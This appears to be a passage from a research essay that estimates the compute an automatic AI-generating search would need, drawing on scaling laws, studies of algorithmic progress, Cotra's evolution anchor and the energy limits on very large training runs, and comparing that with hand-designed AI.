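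Even using every AI chip in the world would not close a very large shortfall in compute. If a frontier run uses 2.5 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity for two months, using all of it for a year would provide 240 times as much compute. The largest run would grow by the same factor in 3.4 years if its compute increased 5x a year. If an AI-GA needs a million times as much compute as the largest run, it would need more than 4,000 times what all the chips could provide in a year.

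The candidates in a search can train separately, so they don't all have to be in the same data centre. Limits on the power available at one site should therefore matter less to an AI-GA than to a single large training run, as long as each candidate fits on the chips at one site.

A large laboratory could provide the most compute for a search. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use is split roughly equally among training, experiments and running finished models. If OpenAI split its chips the same way, the equivalent of about 570,000 H100s would have gone to experiments at the end of 2025. According to Denain and Wu, companies use this part of their compute to try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. These experiments are in effect the outer loop of the manual path, with researchers deciding what to try next. An AI-GA would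 need the same chips, so a laboratory would have to expect more from an automatic search than from its researchers' experiments to run one.

Laboratories have sometimes devoted a lot of compute to searches. In Epoch AI's table, an architecture search that Google Brain published in November 2016 used about a third as much compute as the largest training run known at the time. The record has since grown about 75,000-fold, so a search would need to grow by the same factor to reach that share today.

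A company founded to build an AI-GA would have much less computing power. The $650 million that Recursive had raised when it launched would rent about 31,600 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour, equal to 0.2 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training took. A search that tried 10,000 candidates could use 4 × 10^22 FLOP on each, about an eighth of what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020.

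## What hand-designed AI has gained from the same growth

People who design AI by hand have also benefited from the growth in compute that an AI-GA needs. Language models, their best-known success, improved greatly as developers trained them with more compute. Developers also found designs that gain more from each increase in compute. So as computers improve, an AI-GA may get closer to its threshold without narrowing the gap with hand-designed AI.

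### The Bitter Lesson and what it supports

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) sets out the history that Clune's argument relies on. Sutton wrote that most AI researchers work as if their computers will never get faster, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But much more compute becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and general methods that can use it then overtake methods with human knowledge built in.

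Sutton's first example is chess, where a program that searched very deeply through possible moves beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This dismayed researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, with programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, entrants to a US government competition in the 1970s that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more calculation. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get, and that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" for discovering how the world works.

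In these examples, compute replaced human knowledge of a subject, such as chess or phonetics. Clune extends the lesson to human knowledge of how to build a learner, which the examples don't cover. As in vision, people designed the winning methods in the other fields. They wrote the search that beat Kasparov, devised the training by self-play and chose the statistical models for speech. A hand-designed learning method trained with a lot of compute fits the lesson as well as an AI-GA does.

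Sutton wrote in the essay that the search should be "by our methods, not by us", which leaves people to design the methods. Although he also wanted AI that "can discover like we can", without human discoveries already in it, his lesson would favour AI-GAs in particular only if hand-designed learning methods help at first and then stop improving, as he says hand-coded knowledge does.

Searching for learning methods also takes more computation per candidate than searching chess positions, because each candidate has to be tested by training a network, while a chess program can examine a position in a tiny fraction of a second. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) republished the essay and asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. He left the question open, and designing learning methods is one of the harder cases.

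### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still supplied knowledge, but in a different place. For example, people designed convolution to let a network recognise an object anywhere in an image. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more compute. People also choose a suitable architecture and training procedure for most problems.

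Researchers also put knowledge into the training data. Brooks described a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Any driver knows that stop signs are red, but the network couldn't reliably tell an object's colour from the pixels. Someone could design a part that corrects for lighting, or assemble and label enough images for the network to learn the correction. In his view, both build in knowledge. He concluded that a fair comparison has to count everything that goes into a solution, including human ingenuity.

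He also expected the slowdown of Moore's law and the high cost of training to make this approach unsustainable. Since then, AI chips have kept getting cheaper per calculation, and large companies have paid for much larger training runs. His point about human work has held up better. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

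The manual path isn't necessarily cheaper overall. An AI-GA would use a lot of compute rediscovering things like convolution, but it would save much of the work that Brooks describes. That would be worthwhile if compute became cheap enough compared with researchers' time.

### Who held the ImageNet record

Clune cited AmoebaNet, an architecture found by an evolutionary search at Google, as the ImageNet record-holder in 2019. It classified about 84 per cent of the test images correctly, the best result for networks trained only on ImageNet's images. Facebook had already reached 85.4 per cent in 2018 with ResNeXt, a hand-designed network that it first trained on Instagram photos.

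Over the next two years, searched and hand-designed networks performed similarly. By 2020 a version of Google's EfficientNet had reached about 88 per cent. A search had found its small base network, and researchers had worked out how to enlarge it. In October 2020 the Vision Transformer, a hand-designed network adapted from language models, did about as well. EfficientNet passed 90 per cent in early 2021 with a new training method. From mid-2021, hand-designed transformers and hybrids of transformers with convolutional networks took the lead, reaching 91 per cent in 2022.

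In February 2023 Google researchers raised the record by 0.1 percentage points by training a hand-designed hybrid with Lion, a learning rule that automatic search had found. Search still produced useful parts, but searched architectures did not stay ahead as compute grew. The later records all relied on large collections of additional images, so they are not a comparison of architectures alone.

### How language models turn compute into better predictions

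Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers designed in 2017. Its main component is attention, which lets the network draw on whichever earlier parts of a text are most relevant. Developers train the network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. They measure its errors with the loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct token a higher probability.

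Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the size of a model and the amount of training data. A widely used one, published by DeepMind in 2022 and known as the Chinchilla law, is:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model gets bigger and sees more data.

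For a developer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formula gives the lowest loss for a model with about 5.8 billion weights, trained on about 370 billion tokens. That loss is 1.69 + 0.19 + 0.24, or 2.12, which means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 12 per cent on (geometric) average. With ten times as much compute, the loss falls to 1.99 and the probability rises to 13.6 per cent. Under the formula, the probability can't exceed 18.5 per cent, because the 1.69 stays the same however much compute is used.

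Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss that a better model could avoid. Halving this avoidable loss takes about 90 times as much compute, which would take 2.8 years to reach if compute grows 5x a year, or 11 years at 1.49x. The returns diminish predictably, so a developer can estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it, but nobody has a comparable formula for an AI-GA.

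The formula predicts loss, not what a model can do, and since 2024 much of the improvement in models' abilities has come from sources other than lower loss. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, its models improved because of additional training after the initial text prediction, especially reinforcement learning. This training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that this change improved models about as much as using ten times more compute in the initial training, though each answer costs more to produce.

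So when one way of using compute became less productive, researchers designed another. This is some evidence against the idea that hand-designed learning methods soon stop improving, though it covers only a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects ideas to matter more from now on. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research beginning in 2026.

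### How much came from ideas

Researchers usually measure the value of an idea by how much compute it saves. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from hundreds of past models that such gains had reduced the compute needed by about 3x a year. The later Epoch AI post gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

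The range is so wide partly because companies often don't say how much compute they used and some of the calculations are unreliable. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If progress continued at that rate for a year, methods would become 244 million times more efficient. More likely, one company already had better methods than the other.

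Estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all imply costs halving every six to eight months. Two are about training, and the third is about running a finished model. The post attributes most of the gain in the third to training small models on the output of larger ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the gains by experiment. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the components saved less than half the compute. Together, the newer components and the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

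They then trained networks of different sizes to see how the gains changed with scale. Newer components helped by about the same factor at every size they tried, but the advantage of the transformer over the LSTM grew. On their fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM:

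| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6x |

The Chinchilla law gives a better balance between model size and training text. Under an earlier rule, a developer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have trained a model with about 50 billion weights on 43 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, the developer would use the same compute to train a much smaller model on nearly nine times as much text, and could match the larger model's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

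These results come from very small experiments, so the large total is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in slope and found them negligible. Their data included large models, but it covered past models from many developers, which makes the effect of the architecture harder to isolate.

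If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, an AI-GA has to find something that scales even better. It can use transformers too, but it benefits less from them if it divides its compute among many candidates. If it divides its compute equally among 10,000 candidates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 13 times smaller than it would be for one model using all the compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of gains that depend on scale. In this example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. If algorithm quality is 1,000 and compute is 100, better algorithms add nothing until compute has grown tenfold.

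The measured rate of progress even depends on which model we use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues find that a series of ever larger transformers becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with a slightly simpler transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such effects as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past progress.

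### The contribution of better data

Some of the gain that people attribute to algorithms comes from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

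The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. This supports Brooks's view that people had moved their effort into the data. The largest gains in this experiment therefore came from deciding what the learner should learn from, which Clune thought would be the hardest part of the work to automate.

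Patel and Han warn that the balance may be different for large models, which have room for lower-quality text. They also think compute savings understate what model designers achieved. Much of that work stopped training from breaking down as models grew, which made it possible to use more compute. An AI-GA would need the same reliability, and it could start from what human designers have learned.

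The result isn't entirely bad for automatic search. Patel and Han mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comment that it looks like automated researchers could achieve much of the progress in data by trying different collections and measuring the results. But choosing good text from the web is a much narrower task than inventing new environments, and the supply of web text is limited.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

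An AI-GA uses compute to do work that researchers do on the manual path, so it matters how well compute can replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They were studying what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, but their estimate also bears on the race between the two paths.

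They looked at how much compute the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Economists call σ the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either holds back research.

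Whitfill and Wu got an estimate of 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. That suggests compute can replace researchers quite easily. But the companies' models also grew during these years, and testing an idea on a bigger model takes more compute. In a second version, they therefore measured research compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could run. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers can't replace each other at all.

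Both versions start from the fact that compute became cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee. In the first, companies used cheap compute to replace some of the researchers' work. In the second, they needed more compute because each experiment had become bigger. The statistics don't establish which explanation is right, and the data are weak, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The authors didn't know how much compute the companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they spent on training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

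The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute was calculated differently. The paper describes the result as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 indicates substitutes, while 0.89 indicates complements. More than a year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still leaves open whether a lack of compute for experiments would hold back AI research.

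If compute and researchers are substitutes, an AI-GA can more easily do without human designers, but the manual path can also more easily continue when compute is scarce. If they are complements, a slowdown in compute hurts both paths, and extra compute without researchers achieves little. The estimates describe companies that had many researchers, so they provide little evidence about a search that tries to do without them.

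### Whether a language model counts as hand-designed

These results support the manual path only if language models belong to it, and there is a reasonable case that they belong only partly or not at all. Clune himself says that learning everything from a few simple blocks looks more like an AI-GA. A language model learns grammar, facts and some ability to plan from predicting text, without anyone designing a part for each. It can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which resembles the learned learning algorithms in his second pillar.

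The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give this view some support. Their modern transformer contains at least seven items from Clune's list of building blocks, including attention, normalisation and a learning-rate schedule. But when they replaced four of its components with older versions, the model still improved with compute at almost the same rate. A few choices seem to have mattered much more than the rest.

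However, people designed the transformer, chose gradient descent, and decided which text and reinforcement-learning tasks to train on. No outer loop had to propose and test thousands of complete learners. Clune distinguished text generation from AI-GAs in 2019, when he wrote that no amount of compute spent on training a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text would suddenly make it sentient, whereas an AI-GA project might. He also expected hybrids that would be hard to classify.

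Counting language models as AI-GAs would make his prediction much easier to satisfy, but it would also change the prediction. The objection about cost applies to a search that trains many candidates, and a developer can train a language model without such a search. If we classify systems by who makes the design choices, language models belong to the manual path, and their success fits his expectation that this path would produce the better systems at first.

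It does weaken one of his reasons for expecting AI-GAs to win in the end, which is that people would have to find and combine many building blocks. If systems like today's language models can become general AI with a few more human ideas, people designing AI by hand have much less left to do, and an AI-GA has less time to catch up.

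## The cost of repeating natural evolution

Natural selection shows that an automatic search can produce general intelligence, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. The best-known estimate of the compute needed to repeat that search is about 10^41 FLOP, far more than growth in computing can plausibly supply. An AI-generating algorithm is therefore feasible only if it can skip almost all of that computation.

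*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two arguments from evolution. The first is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it too. This supports hand-engineering as much as AI-GAs. The second is that genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary search, would produce intelligence again on a fast enough computer. This supports AI-GAs in particular, but only if someone can build such a computer.

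### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution by counting the neurons in the animals that natural selection acted on. They left out the evolution of features such as the chemistry that powers cells, because computers run on electricity. In a genetic algorithm, the test that decides which candidates reproduce usually takes the most computation. To test an animal's intelligence, a program would probably have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts, so the number of neurons matters more than the number of animals.

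About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom gave each of them as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, which is generous because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they raised to 10^25 to account for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, since fewer than 10^7 people were alive before farming and they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

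Simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years means simulating about 3 × 10^41 seconds of neuron activity. The total compute depends on how detailed the simulation is:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron per second | Total FLOP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
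| Electrical behaviour of each part of the cell | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The paper's result, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, is the speed in operations per second that a computer would need to finish in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end seems about a thousand times too low, because the model in the paper that needs the least computation gives 10^34 FLOPS.

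Japan's K computer, the fastest supercomputer at the time, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, which is 15 to 28 orders of magnitude short of the paper's range. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, and at that rate closing the gap would take between 100 and 188 years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not be enough, and that more hardware or a longer run would add only a few orders of magnitude. The growth they assumed, 1.41x a year, is close to the rate at which the price-performance of AI chips has improved since.

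### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a similar estimate to forecast transformative AI (TAI). Her report compares the compute needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, or anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain does from birth to about age 32, roughly 10^24 FLOP. The highest is the computation that all animal brains have done since the first neurons.

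Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago and rounded the time since then to 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Each did about 10,000 FLOP a second, or slightly more than one FLOP a second for each connection between its neurons. Together they did 10^25 FLOP a second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Using a very simple model of a neuron, Shulman and Bostrom got a total about 3,000 times higher, because they counted more neurons and assumed more computation for each.

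Cotra called these rough guesses and gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, but she thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that this much compute or less could train a transformative system with 2020 methods if researchers had the necessary data and environments. That is a big assumption for an AI-GA, since Clune thought generating the environments would probably be the hardest part.

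Another approach starts from the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe a calculation by Ege Erdil, who took Earth's energy budget to be 4 × 10^24 joules a year. He worked out how much computation physics would allow with that energy, reduced the figure greatly to account for waste, and got 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed instead that Earth computes as efficiently as a human body, and got an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

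Their figure is hard to reproduce from that description. A human body uses about 100 watts and, by Cotra's estimate, its brain does 10^15 FLOP a second, so the body gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Their figure is lower, so it must include further reductions, presumably for energy that never reached an animal. Such choices can change the answer by a factor of millions, so the closeness of their figure to Cotra's 10^41 is weak confirmation.

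### Why growth in computing won't reach 10^41 FLOP

Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 14.3 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's figure. The waiting-time formula gives 20 years if compute grows 5x a year and 110 years if it grows 1.35x. At the faster rate, someone could repeat evolution in the 2040s.

The energy required makes a run of 10^41 FLOP impossible. The 10^29 FLOP run projected for 2030 would draw about 10 gigawatts. If it lasted four months, it would use about 10^17 joules, or one joule for every 10^12 FLOP. At that efficiency, the 10^41 FLOP run would need 10^29 joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so that is about 170 million years of energy use at the current rate.

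Better chips would help, but not nearly enough. If energy efficiency improved 1.49x a year for 20 years, the run would still need about 50,000 years of the world's present energy use. Landauer's principle also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each FLOP erases 100 to 1,000 bits, as Erdil assumed for evolution, a computer operating at this limit would still need 50 to 500 years of world energy use. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less, but nobody has built a large reversible computer.

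The financial cost is just as unrealistic. The equipment for the 2030 run would cost about $200 billion. If price-performance then improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, the equipment for 10^41 FLOP would cost about $3 × 10^20 in 2046, around three million times the world's annual economic output.

The formula gives such a short wait because it assumes constant growth, which budgets can't sustain at 5x a year. The slower rate depends only on hardware, but hardware can't keep improving for that long either. If the energy for a run stayed at Grok 4's level, reaching 10^41 FLOP would require chips tens of millions of times more efficient than Landauer's principle allows. Chips and budgets still have room to improve, so it is reasonable to extrapolate growth over two or three orders of magnitude, but not over fourteen.

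At 10^12 FLOP per joule, all the energy the world uses in a year would be enough for 6 × 10^32 FLOP. Even with that unrealistic amount of energy, an AI-GA would have to need less than a hundred-millionth of the compute in Cotra's estimate.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Counting only neurons leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out that a program simulating neurons must also simulate what they respond to, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. He didn't know how detailed the environment would have to be. His examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, which takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP a second, to a planet like Earth with a complex atmosphere, which might be far beyond the capacity of any existing supercomputer.

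Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation simulating the environment would add. Running the hardware for one copy of Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer used for atmospheric simulation would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for neurons, but they cover only a single world, and one copy of Minecraft can't hold 10^21 animals. If each animal needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, fifty million times the computation for the neurons. Cotra's estimate allows only 10,000 FLOP a second for each animal's brain, so if the environment needs more than that per animal, it would account for most of the computation.

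The most extreme estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt review comes from a blog post, which calculates that simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP. This assumes one FLOP per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider much too low. Shulman and Bostrom thought this level of detail was unnecessary. They argued that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and that a program might test an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life. They also considered using robots in the real world, which needs no simulation, but robots would have to live in real time, so evolution could take millions of years.

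Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and gave up after about 15 hours. They also noted that an estimate for a simplified world is based on someone's guess about what would be enough, rather than on what evolution needed. The amount of computation artificial environments would need therefore has to be determined by experiment and can't be inferred from the history of life.

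Evolution also had a way of describing brains that it could search. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* objects that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that both contains general intelligence and is efficient to search. Without such a set, the evolution anchor may not be an upper limit, because a search of the wrong set would fail however much compute it had.

### Whether evolution on Earth was lucky

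All these estimates assume that evolution only has to run once. Shulman and Bostrom explain why our own existence isn't good evidence for this. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened on most planets. This is an observation selection effect, since we could only have observed a success. If it takes a million Earths on average to produce human-level intelligence, simply repeating evolution would take 10^47 FLOP instead of 10^41.

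Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as intelligent beings that evolved. All of them come from planets where evolution succeeded, so you can't infer anything from your existence about how hard it was. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories with more observers like you. In the example, this raises the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by a factor of 10^1000, which outweighs almost any evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people would object to learning so much about biology from so little evidence.

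Anyone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption needs evidence that observers wouldn't find on every planet that produced them. One source is intelligence that evolved separately from ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory and tool use, and so did crows. So evolving a clever animal from a simple nervous system is probably not extremely hard. We can't infer from this how hard it was for neurons to evolve, since nervous systems evolved only once, or for human intelligence to evolve from abilities like a crow's.

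The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps intelligence required. Suppose these steps must happen in sequence, and each would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n of them by time t is proportional to t^n, so when there are many steps, the few planets that succeed mostly do so shortly before they become uninhabitable. Earth may have had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when humans appeared. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have produced intelligence that early. By the same reasoning, hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. The timing doesn't limit how hard each step was, though, because on a planet that succeeds, a step with odds of one in a thousand takes about as long as one with odds of one in a trillion.

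Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's view that the correction for luck is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10^47. Erdil also argued that if all the important abilities evolved within the last 10 million years, no correction may be needed, because a hard step is unlikely to occur in so short a period. Both conclusions depend heavily on Hanson's model. An engineer could also lose less computation to bad luck by saving promising populations, so that a failed search needn't start over.

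### How much of evolution an AI-GA could skip

Evolution was also a very inefficient way to produce intelligence, because natural selection wasn't directed at that goal. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. In dangerous surroundings, animals died before learning could benefit them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it can get stuck on designs that an engineer could improve.

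Cotra adds that populations were as large as their habitats could support, which is probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also had a large effect on which animals reproduced, while engineers could design tests of the abilities they want that depend less on luck. She still left her estimate at 10^41, partly to make up for computation she had omitted, such as simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons.

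Nobody knows how much compute these improvements would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Subtracting those from Cotra's figure gives very different prospects for an AI-GA:

| Savings | Remaining compute | How much that is (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 FLOP | About 1,700 years of present world energy use, at 10^12 FLOP per joule |
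| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 FLOP | 100 times the run projected for 2030 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 FLOP | A few hours on a laptop |

If spending grew only as fast as the economy after 2030, the largest run would reach 10^31 FLOP in about 2041. So whether repeating evolution is impossible or just expensive depends almost entirely on how much computation can be saved, which we don't know from studying evolution.

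Starting the search later in evolutionary history saves less computation than we might expect. Humans and chimpanzees split about 6 million years ago. If 10 million of our ancestors were alive at every point since then, and each had a modern human brain, their brains performed about 2 × 10^36 FLOP in total. That is 50,000 times less than Cotra's total but still four billion times more than Grok 4's training. The search would also have to start with an artificial animal as capable as an ape.

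Existing AI provides some evidence that large savings are possible. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The animals in Cotra's estimate together performed more computation than that every second, so if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. But people designed these systems, trained them mostly with gradient descent and gave them human data to learn from, so the savings show that human engineering is far more efficient than natural selection. That is encouraging for the manual path. An AI-GA would share some of this advantage, but how much depends on how many choices it leaves to the search.

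In a 2021 thought experiment, "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (an OOM is an order of magnitude), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what researchers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times more compute. One of his suggestions was the kind of shortcut Clune hoped for, evolving intelligence in a purpose-built artificial world. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. Even then, the search would have to use about 300,000 times less compute than Cotra estimated for natural evolution.

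### Whether biology is a guide to the cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, rejected the whole approach in his essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that progress in AI depends on new kinds of methods, and that the compute used by brains or by evolution is a poor guide to how much a new method will need. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat a comparison from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, in which a Victorian scientist predicts when people will build spaceships by extrapolating the size of ships until one is as big as the Moon. The prediction fails because building a spaceship depends on having rockets rather than on the size of the ship.

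If Yudkowsky is right, the evolution estimate is nearly useless for predicting an AI-GA's threshold. That doesn't favour AI-GAs, because human researchers could also discover the new method and use it in a hand-designed system. Carl Shulman replied that researchers usually find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available, so progress still depends mainly on hardware.

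Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast found Cotra and Yudkowsky each partly right. Cotra had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well, and AI had continued to improve predictably with compute. The review judged that no change of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred, although reasoning models were a smaller break from the trend. But Yudkowsky was closer on timing, having argued that general AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because someone would find better ones.

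The evolution anchor, which Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP (the review misreports it as 10^45), contributed very little to her forecast's error. According to the review, the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and the forecast barely changes if we keep only the one based on a human brain that plans over hours or days. Putting measured growth rates into a later version of the model moves its date for general AI to 2030. Because the evolution anchor had so little effect on the forecast, the parts that turned out well don't support it either. Those parts concern hand-designed networks trained with a tiny fraction of the compute in her evolution estimate.

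Cotra's other anchors allow a rough comparison between the two paths. Her median estimates for training an ordinary neural network with 2020 methods run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how far ahead the system has to plan. On those figures, repeating evolution would take between a thousand and ten billion times more compute than training a hand-designed network, so an AI-GA would have to reduce evolution's compute by at least that factor to match the manual path.

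## The cost of searching for architectures and learning algorithms

Since 2016, researchers have run large automatic searches for architectures and learning algorithms, two of Clune's three pillars. For these two, we therefore have measurements of the compute required as well as guesses based on natural evolution. The compute needed to find a good image classifier fell more than a thousandfold in two years. But those savings depended on people choosing a narrow set of designs to search and on testing each design with very little compute, and an AI-GA may not be able to rely on either.

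### Outer loop times inner loop

Written as a formula, the multiplication behind the cost objection is:

total cost = number of candidates × cost of training and testing each one

The first large architecture search, at Google, trained 12,800 candidates. Training that many systems with as much compute as Grok 4 each would take 6.4 × 10^30 FLOP, or 64 times the compute of the training run projected for 2030.

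Waiting makes such a search affordable, but it doesn't let the search catch up. If the largest affordable budget grows 5x a year, a developer could pay for 12,800 runs the size of Grok 4 about six years after Grok 4. By then the manual path could put the same budget into one run 12,800 times bigger. A search that divides the largest budget equally among N candidates is always testing systems of a size that a single run could have reached earlier:

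lag in years = log10(N) / g

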